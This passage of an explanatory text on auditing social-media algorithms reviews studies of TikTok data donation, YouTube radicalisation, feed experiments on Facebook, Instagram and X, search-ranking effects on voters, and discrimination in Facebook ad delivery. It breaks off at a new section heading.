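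Donated records can also show how much of a feed the platform has personalised. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same donations in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, classing each recommendation as "exploit" or "explore". An exploit video was linked to the user's past behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. An explore video had no such link, and TikTok was presumably using it to test for new interests. Between 30% and 50% of a user's first thousand videos were exploit videos, and likes and follows influenced personalisation most.

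Shared hashtags are weak evidence of personalisation, because two videos can both carry a popular tag by chance. The team therefore compared the results with a randomised baseline and with feeds from automated accounts. When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated the analysis with new automated accounts, the lower end of the range had dropped and following accounts mattered much less. TikTok may have changed its recommender, or automated accounts may not behave enough like the original donors.

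Viewing records also become harder to interpret as videos disappear. TikTok's files identify videos only by number, so researchers have to look up each one's content. Of the 4.9 million different videos in the donated histories, about 0.8 million had been deleted or made private by the time the researchers looked. The missing videos matter for an audit of harm because those a platform has removed for breaking its rules are probably among the worst that users saw.

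### Who donates

Few people donate their platform data to researchers. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* followed 2,318 German social media users. The researchers offered them €5 for a first donation and €3 for each further one. Only 5.8% of TikTok users and 8.2% of Instagram users donated a usable file, and 12.8% of participants donated for at least one platform. Six months later, 68% of those donors had left the study or did not donate again.

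Reluctance only partly explains why many people don't donate their platform data. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) found that around 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users were willing to donate, but only about a third of those succeeded. Completed donations can also lack the data researchers need. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 466 Americans submitted TikTok files, but only 119 of the files contained a watch history.

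Small donor samples are a problem mainly because donors differ from other users. The video-delivery study *SILC* (2026) recruited 100 TikTok donors with posters and social media announcements, and 67% were women and 60% were aged 18 to 24. Researchers can correct for age and sex by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but not for traits they haven't measured, such as people's shame about the data they would donate.

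Ethics rules make this worse because they usually let participants delete entries before donating. The German study found that mostly first-time donors deleted entries, and that their deletions left the data significantly less complete. If people delete what embarrasses them, auditors looking for compulsive or extreme viewing lose the entries they need.

### Who watches extremist videos on YouTube

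Browsing panels avoid some of these problems because the tracking runs in the background and the samples can be very large. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used records from 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, viewers did not watch more radical videos as a session went on, which they would be expected to do if recommendations were pulling them towards such videos. People who watched far-right videos also tended to visit similar sites outside YouTube, and between 36% and 41% of views of radical videos began outside YouTube.

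This is good evidence that many viewers were already interested in the material. But the panel recorded only the pages people opened, so its records can't show whether YouTube offered them far more extreme videos than they chose.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues closed this gap with a browser extension. From July to December 2020, it saved copies of the YouTube pages that 1,181 Americans opened, including the recommendations beside each video. The team's "extremist" and "alternative" channels correspond roughly to the far-right and "anti-woke" channels in the earlier panel.

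Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched one from an alternative channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people, which is too few to learn much about the heaviest viewers.

The audience had mostly sought the material out. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of such channels. Hostility toward women, measured in a survey two years earlier, also predicted viewing. Using a model, the team estimated that the most hostile participants watched 51 minutes of extremist videos a week and the least hostile about five seconds, although the plausible range for the first estimate ran from 7 minutes to nearly six hours.

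To look for rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, each narrowing the cases that met the one before:

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
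| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. The researchers call their results a lower bound. The extension did not cover phones, and the study began after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to show less "borderline" content. The two subscription conditions are also strict. If someone had subscribed to an extremist channel in 2018 because YouTube recommended it, the test would count all their later viewing as their own choice. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also notes that neither panel study rules out the possibility that a recommendation first led viewers to such videos.

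Rare events can still affect a lot of people. If the 1% figure held for all of the roughly 250 million American adults, 2.5 million (margin of error 750,000 to 4.5 million) would have followed a recommendation to extremist material within about five months. Similarly, the small far-right audience in Hosseinmardi's earlier panel corresponded to about 335,000 Americans a month. These are counts of exposure, though, and most people who watch one extremist video presumably come to no harm.

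A platform can also contribute to harm without converting anybody, by recommending extremist videos to people who already watch them. When someone was watching an extremist video on YouTube, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to another extremist channel. In Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who worked on the study, objects to how YouTube handles extremist content, saying the platform is "hosting it for free and funneling it to subscribers".

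### Replaying a real user's history

Panels show what people did with recommendations available, but not what the same people would have watched if they had simply accepted them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined panel data with automated accounts to find out. They worked as follows:

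1. They took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched, from a panel of 87,988 Americans.
2. Four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, with pauses and viewing times based on the person's own. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four.
3. One account went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three took theirs from YouTube: one always played the top "up next" suggestion, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
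4. The team compared how partisan the second 60 videos were for each account.

They defined the user's preference as

preference = partisanship of the user's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

Suppose the user's own videos average 0.20 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and those of the "up next" account average 0.12. The preference is the difference, 0.08, meaning the user watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have led them to. A negative number would mean the recommender was pushing the user towards more partisan videos.

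The team ran the experiment for 125 people, up to three times each. They deliberately included 93 people with far-right viewing histories, although such histories made up only about 1% of the total. Using real people's histories is one advantage over ordinary sock puppets, such as those of Haroon and colleagues, which may watch a more extreme mix of videos than any real person does.

For centrist users, the mix of videos was much the same across the four accounts. For far-right users, the videos on the accounts that followed recommendations were less partisan than those the users had chosen. This gap was widest for the heaviest viewers and did not close as the accounts played more videos. A smaller experiment with far-left users gave similar results.

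The team also had automated accounts switch from a far-right user's history to a centrist's, to see how quickly YouTube's recommendations would change. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. They stayed on the homepage longer when the far-right history was longer.

### How much is the user's choice?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that YouTube's recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence. The first half of that conclusion goes beyond what the design can show. If six of the 30 videos in a sidebar are extreme and a user always picks an extreme one, 100% of the videos the user watches will be extreme, compared with 20% for an account that picks at random. The method attributes the whole difference to the user, although the user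 may have found those videos only because YouTube recommended them. The experiment does show that passively accepting YouTube's suggestions would not have made these people's viewing more partisan.

The "preference" is also not independent of past recommendations. The control account replayed the histories of people who had been using YouTube for months or years, and the recommender may have helped form their tastes. The experiment has practical limits too. It used desktop histories from 2021 and 2022 on the YouTube of early 2023, compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and gave every video from a channel the same political score.

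*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) measured whether viewers' opinions changed, which neither of the earlier panel studies did. The researchers surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and August 2022 about issues such as abortion and vaccines, and asked how willing they were to support illegal or violent action for their own side. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with those of 286 whose views had changed little.

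The people who became more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. Yet the angry language in what they watched fell by more than a quarter during the year, while it rose by 11% in the other group. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that increasingly angry videos radicalise people. The significance tests also make small differences look more certain than they are, because they compared 100,000 resampled videos per group even though one group contained only 52 people.

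Chandio and Nithyanand also suggest that the argument over users and algorithms leaves out video creators. They found that changes in what creators produced generally came before changes in what people watched. For anger, in the group that became more extreme, the influence between creators and audiences seemed to run both ways. Timing alone cannot establish cause, since a news event could prompt creators to post first and audiences to watch later. But if creators make angry videos because the recommender rewards them, comparing recommendations with users' choices would miss part of the recommender's influence.

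### Obstacles to collecting the data

Independent researchers depend on data access that platforms can withdraw. Zannettou and colleagues turned to data donation partly because rule changes at Twitter and Reddit had essentially shut researchers out of large datasets. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers and journalists had used to follow what spread on Facebook and Instagram.

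Most platforms' terms also forbid scraping. In 2021, Facebook cited this ban when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension recorded the political advertisements volunteers saw. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over its use of data from the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, but the cost of defending a lawsuit can ruin a small organisation even if it wins.

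Donation is harder for a platform to block because the law gives each user a right to the file, but a platform can still make the file difficult to get or use. *Fulfilling data access obligations* lists 14 problems researchers have met, most caused by platforms not complying with the law. Some platforms do not tell users when or how they can get their data, and others supply incomplete files or unexplained measures. During the German study, Facebook changed the structure of its files between the two rounds of donations, and the researchers' software lost an unknown number of donations. Instagram's files covered only the last seven days of viewing and TikTok's about three months, so a researcher who wants to follow someone's feed for a year has to persuade that person to donate repeatedly.

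## Measuring effects on political opinion with field experiments

Even a complete record of what a person saw on a platform would not show whether it changed their mind. If people with angry feeds think worse of their political opponents, the feeds may have caused the hostility, or hostile people may have followed angry accounts. Surveying the same people twice doesn't identify the cause, because news events can change both people's opinions and what they watch. Audits that use automated accounts, such as the TikTok election audit, can't measure effects on opinion because the accounts have no opinions.

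Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly deciding which feed each real user gets, as in an A/B test. Both groups then live through the same news events, so those events cannot explain a difference in their opinions. Comparisons of people who chose their own feeds are weaker evidence, because researchers can adjust only for the differences they know about.

### Three ways to change a real feed

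The most powerful design needs the platform's cooperation, because the company can alter any part of the ranking for tens of thousands of users and record everything they do on the platform. But outsiders may not learn what else the company changed during the experiment.

Researchers can also pay users to switch settings. Some platforms offer both an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so a team can randomly assign people to one of them without asking the company. This tests the platform's actual recommender, but only against the alternatives the platform offers, and participants may switch back to the feed they prefer.

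Researchers can use a browser extension that reorders posts to create a feed that the platform doesn't offer. But these extensions work only in desktop browsers, and researchers can't draw on all of the platform's posts. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, explain that this approach is appealing because platforms rarely cooperate and, even when they do, may later change their systems so much that the findings no longer apply.

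Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, which means hostility towards the opposing party. A common measure is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings about a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments of the first kind took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 academics. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds and could not censor the findings. Iyer (2023) recounts in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in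 ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

In the best-known experiment, a team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group on each platform got a chronological feed while the others kept the usual algorithmic one.

The change had a large effect on what people saw. Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) gives these figures:

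| Type of content | Facebook: usual share of feed, and change under the chronological feed | Instagram: usual share of feed, and change under the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5%, up by 15.2% | 5.3%, up by 4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6%, up by 68.8% | 1.3%, up by 22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2%, down by 43% | 1.6%, no decrease |

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people with the algorithmic feed. Their use was 37% above that of the average American user, compared with 73% above for people with the algorithmic feed.

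Yet the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, polarization over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The researchers did not rule out that Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms had polarized people. Three months may be too short to undo the influence of platforms that people have used for years, and people also get political information elsewhere. Participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could affect what those friends passed on.

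Two other features of the experiment make the null result harder to interpret. The chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, so opposite effects on opinion could have cancelled out. Participants also spent some of the time they saved on other platforms with recommendation systems. Iyer reports that those with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

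Changing the feed in other ways produced similar results. When researchers removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds, political news fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Polarization did not change significantly, but people knew less about the news, because reshares had brought them more trustworthy news than untrustworthy news. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment on 23,377 users that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the team had specified in advance. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%, which also made no measurable difference, even among participants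 who had seen a lot of this content before.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few months of a somewhat better feed would make American voters less polarized. They provide less evidence about how those voters became polarized.

### A control group that changed

Meta altered its ranking while the chronological-feed experiment was running. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group had the normal algorithmic feed, so the baseline for comparison changed during the study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objects that the published paper did not report these measures and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

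Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The experiment ran for 40 days before that period and 50 days within it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The chronological feed contained 1.69 times as much untrustworthy content as the algorithmic one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, applied throughout the experiment and affected only the algorithmic feed, the ratio without them would have been 1.28 (1.69 × 0.76). The true correction could be smaller, since the measures covered only part of the experiment, or larger, since a surge of election misinformation may have hidden some of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

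The original researchers replied in a letter to *Science*, which had published their paper. They had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That general caution is fair, but it doesn't tell readers that the system changed partway through the study. Courthouse News reports Wagner as saying that Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

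The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the one about attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the attitude results might not replicate either if the emergency measures also affected, say, how much partisan news people saw. The experiment that removed 70% of untrustworthy content found no measurable effect, which is some evidence against this. But it took place during the same election, so its control group may also have seen unusually little untrustworthy content.

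Guess and his colleagues registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its ranking. A company that knew researchers were studying its feed could in principle improve it until the study ended. Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Meta did this, and the election gave Meta an obvious separate reason to change its ranking.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used the second design. They paid people to use either the algorithmic feed, "For you", or the chronological one, "Following", and didn't need X's cooperation because users could already choose between the two. The experiment ran in the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump.

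The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second, on average seven weeks later. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and return for the second survey.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The team could therefore run two experiments at once, one switching the algorithm on for people who began on the chronological feed and the other switching it off for people who began on the algorithmic feed. Each experiment compared people who switched with people who kept their original feed. The Meta experiment had tested only switching the algorithm off.

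The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people began on the chronological feed) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people began on the algorithmic feed) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
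| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the differences in the "on" column except the last are statistically significant, and none in the "off" column are. Some questions had fewer respondents, and only about half of the participants let the team see which accounts they followed. The second row is an average score for how much people prioritized issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, so +4.7 doesn't mean that 4.7% of people changed their minds.

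The estimated effects of switching on the algorithmic feed are fairly small and imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for Republican priorities and from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations. To avoid selecting chance results, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That is below the usual threshold for a "small" effect in psychology, but it came from seven weeks of ordinary use.

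The experiment on switching off had three times as many participants as the other one, so a shortage of data alone does not explain its lack of an effect. The index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations, in a conservative direction. A liberal shift as large as the conservative shift in the other experiment would almost certainly have been visible.

Neither experiment measurably changed partisanship or affective polarization. People who switched the algorithm on came to see some current issues more as Republicans do, but they did not become Republicans or like Democrats less. This difference seems plausible, because a voter may have been loyal to a party for decades but have thought about a particular criminal investigation for only a few weeks.

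Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to measure these differences reliably.

### How the algorithm could have lasting effects

To find out what had caused the shift, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed political activists' posts 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and news organizations' posts 58% less often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more likely.

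Participants saw more liberal posts than conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, about 33% against 17%, in a sample with twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But the algorithm amplified conservative posts relative to what people would have seen from the accounts they followed. X may not have favoured conservatives on purpose. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative at that time and place.

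The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the algorithm's influence on whom people follow. Someone who switches it on sees posts by conservative activists, follows a few of them, and keeps seeing their posts in the chronological feed after switching it off. A user who has had the algorithm for years already follows such accounts, and so still sees their posts after switching it off.

Two findings support this. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, but no more liberal ones. At the end of the experiment, the researchers also compared the two groups' chronological feeds, which exclude anything the algorithm would add. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, a difference that did not exist before the experiment.

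If this is right, the results from X and Meta are compatible. Most people in the Meta experiment had presumably used an algorithmic feed for years, and the chronological feed still showed them the friends, pages and groups they had collected in that time. The explanation also fits some experiments in which people left a platform and so lost those sources too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, from the 2020 election, deactivation reduced support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

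However, no participant in the X experiment switched to the algorithmic feed and then back. The researchers inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two groups, but the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Weighting the groups to match on such traits didn't change the results, but people who turn off a default setting may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. A more direct test would put chronological users on the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, move them back and survey them again months later.

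The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with 13.5% of a typical Facebook feed in the Meta study. Switching on Facebook's algorithm might therefore have little effect on political opinions, even among people who had never used it. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to test now because nearly all Facebook users have already had an algorithmic feed.

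### Correcting for people who used the wrong feed

The differences in the table are intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the feed they were assigned. Some people did not keep to their assignment, so the two groups' feeds differed less than the researchers intended. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in exposure, as Luo and colleagues did for the sleep reminders.

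Among people who ran the extension, 89% were on their assigned feed. Suppose that this rate applies to both groups and that everyone else used the other feed. Then 89% of the algorithmic group and 11% of the chronological group used the algorithm:

difference in exposure = 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78

corrected effect = 4.7 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 6.0 percentage points

The same correction raises the effect on views of the Trump investigations from 5.5 to about 7.1 points. It doesn't make either result more certain, because the confidence intervals widen in proportion. For Republican priorities, the interval now runs from about 0.9 to 11.2.

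The 6.0 is an estimate for "compliers", people who would use whichever feed they were assigned. It depends on several assumptions:

- Assignment affected opinions only through the feed that people used. This would be false if, for example, payment to avoid the algorithm made some participants suspicious of what they had seen on it.
- No "defiers" took part, meaning people who would use the algorithm only if told not to.
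- People either used their assigned feed all the time or not at all. If those who broke the rules divided their time equally between the feeds, the difference in exposure would be 89 points and the corrected effect only 5.3.
- The compliance rate was right for the people in question. The 89% comes from a minority who installed an extension, and it includes those who began on the algorithmic feed, whereas the 4.7 points concern only those who began on the chronological one.

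The difference in exposure could still be 78 points if the last assumption, that both groups complied at the same rate, is wrong. The difference equals the sum of the two groups' compliance rates minus 100%. People who had to change feeds probably complied less often than those who could keep theirs, but rates of 80% and 98% would give the same 78 points as 89% in both groups.

In the full sample, 85.4% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. That rate gives an exposure difference of about 71 points and a corrected effect of 6.6. Gauthier and colleagues used these answers for their own correction and concluded that the correction changed little.

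### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two whole feeds changes many things at once, such as the number of jokes and the amount of news. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used the third design to vary only one kind of content. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a server, where a language model identified political posts that expressed any of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence or opposition to working across party lines. The team counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The server then returned the feed in a new order, which added about three seconds to the initial loading time.

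The researchers ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of the treatment group. In the other, it took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and inserted those that matched the participant's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order did not change. The intervention began after three days and lasted seven. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

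| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control group | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey after the experiment | +2.1 degrees (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, questions within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger on a 100-point scale, questions within the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
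| Sadness on a 100-point scale, questions within the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

This is good evidence that hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. The effects went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them, and did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, so few probably gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

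The size of the effect is harder to judge. Piccardi and colleagues compare a shift of about two degrees to three years' worth of growing hostility between American parties. That comparison overstates the evidence for a week's intervention, because the final survey came only a day after the experiment and the change may not have lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then. Both confidence intervals for warmth also come close to zero.

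Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts also had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. The added posts may have been more striking because they came from outside the person's usual feed, or the similarity may be a coincidence, given how imprecise both estimates are.

Piccardi and colleagues found that reducing hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement, and suggest that a platform could do so with little loss of engagement. However, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The experiment was too small to tell whether this difference was real, but a platform would care about a 16% fall in the rate of likes.

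The reranking experiment found a change in affective polarization, while Gauthier and colleagues found none on the same platform. Differences in design could explain this. Feed-switching experiments test the effect of a platform's whole system, whereas the reranking targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. The reranking team also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and hostile posts made up about a tenth of those feeds before the intervention. On Facebook in 2020, uncivil posts made up about 3% of feeds, which may be one reason why a chronological feed with far fewer of them had no measurable effect on polarization.

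### The order of search results

Some of the largest claims about ranking and elections concern search engines. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which they put pages favouring one candidate at the top of the search results. They reported that this could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that Epstein repeated the 80% figure in the press.

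AcaWiki's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* describes five experiments. The first three were conducted in a San Diego laboratory and concerned an Australian election. The fourth repeated the third online with participants from across the United States, and the fifth involved voters in India during a real election. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) later reported a shift of 39% in a replication, part of a series of experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries.

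The basic finding that people are influenced more by what they see first therefore seems solid under these conditions, but critics doubt how well it applies to real elections. Reason points out that participants in the early experiments spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation search engine, reading about a foreign election they knew nothing about. The search results were almost the only information they had, whereas voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, television and the candidates, often for months. The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* calls a 20% shift among any group of voters implausible on its face.

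The objection about foreign elections applies less to the Indian experiment, because its participants had a real choice to make. But the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of one biased search lasts until polling day, or what happens when the same voter makes other searches and sees other news.

Telling people about the bias may not protect them. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that in one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias shifted even further than the others. They may have shifted more because they had read the results more closely. The researchers did not randomly assign who would notice, so the comparison cannot show that awareness made anyone easier to persuade.

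*The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (Epstein and Flores, 2024) reports still larger shifts, of 52% to 66%, among 1,463 American voters who used a simulated YouTube with a biased order of videos. These experiments measured preferences immediately, on imitation platforms, so their percentages are not comparable with the shifts of about five points that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks on the real X.

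## Testing ad delivery for discrimination

An auditor can test advertising for discrimination without measuring anybody's opinions, because the harm depends on who sees an ad for a job or a home. Some advertisers deliberately exclude women or Black people through a platform's targeting options. Less obviously, an ad can reach mostly men even when the employer targets men and women equally, because the platform decides which members of the target audience see it.

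### How neutral targeting can produce a skewed audience

Each time Facebook has room for an ad, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The highest bid does not always win. The winner is the ad with the highest total value, which Facebook calculates roughly as

total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

The prediction draws on past behaviour, such as which users clicked on similar ads. Suppose an employer bids $10 per click on an ad for lumberjacks, and Facebook predicts a 2% chance that one man will click and a 1.5% chance that one woman will. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 20 cents in his auction and 15 cents in hers. If the best rival ad is worth 17 cents in both auctions, Facebook shows the job ad only to him, so it collects no evidence of whether she would have clicked.

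Prices can also skew an ad's audience. If advertisers compete harder for women, an ad with a small budget will lose a larger share of the auctions for women than for men. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones.

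### Running two ads side by side

When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system helped to create discrimination. Outsiders could not inspect the system, but they could buy ads, so Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on ads to test it.

In a paired-ad audit, the auditor runs two ads that differ in one feature, such as the picture or the job on offer, and compares the people each ad reached. Both ads have the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. More men than women may be online at a given hour, or rival advertisers may be bidding more for one group. Because the two ads run at the same time, those conditions affect both equally and cannot explain why one ad reaches more men than the other.

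Facebook reports the sex of an ad's audience but not its race. Ali and colleagues worked around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so a viewer's location indicated their probable race. For housing ads, they repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case people in Charlotte and Wilmington preferred different housing. About 10% of deliveries went to people outside the chosen regions, whom the team could not classify.

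The team targeted ads for eleven kinds of job at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw ads for taxi drivers were 75% Black. Depending on the housing ad, 51% to 72% of the people who saw it were Black, but the split between men and women varied little. These figures are for particular ads, so they don't show how skewed the audience is for the average job or housing ad.

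Ads for lists of music albums were just as skewed. The audience was 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. Few people would object, since missing an ad for a list of albums does little harm. US law treats housing, jobs and credit differently because they matter much more.

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook chose an ad's audience by predicting who would like it, or by showing it to everybody at first and then following the clicks. They made the ads' pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square although the image data was still in the file. When the ads targeted all American adults, those with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was 58% male, against 44% for those with stereotypically feminine pictures. Viewers could hardly have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the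 pictures and predicted who would like them.

### Separating skew from qualifications

A lumber company could reply that more men than women are qualified lumberjacks, and US law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job genuinely requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore paired ads for the same kind of job at two companies, choosing companies or industries with very different shares of women. For example, anyone qualified to deliver pizza for Domino's is presumably qualified to deliver groceries for Instacart. If ad delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads should reach about the same mix of men and women.

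The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn with three different audiences. The table shows how many of the three tests found a statistically significant difference.

| Job and companies | Women in comparable jobs | Facebook, seeking applicants | Facebook, seeking reach | LinkedIn, seeking applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: Domino's / Instacart | 2% / over 50% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer: Nvidia / Netflix | 19% (all staff) / 35% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
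| Sales: Leith Automotive / Reeds Jewelers | 17.9% / 62% (industry figures) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On Facebook, relatively more women saw the ads from employers or industries that already had more women. LinkedIn's one significant result may well be due to chance, since nine tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 37% probability of producing at least one false positive.

The two Facebook columns help show who is responsible. An employer who asks for applicants wants Facebook to find people likely to respond, so Facebook could blame the skew on that request. But an employer who asks for reach wants as many people as possible to see the ad. The gap shrank under this setting but was still significant in seven of nine tests, so the request for applicants cannot be the whole explanation.

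The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart ad, in which case Facebook's prediction is accurate. Even an accurate prediction can keep a qualified woman from hearing about a job at Domino's. The audit's results cannot show whether the law should excuse that.

### Comparing two proportions

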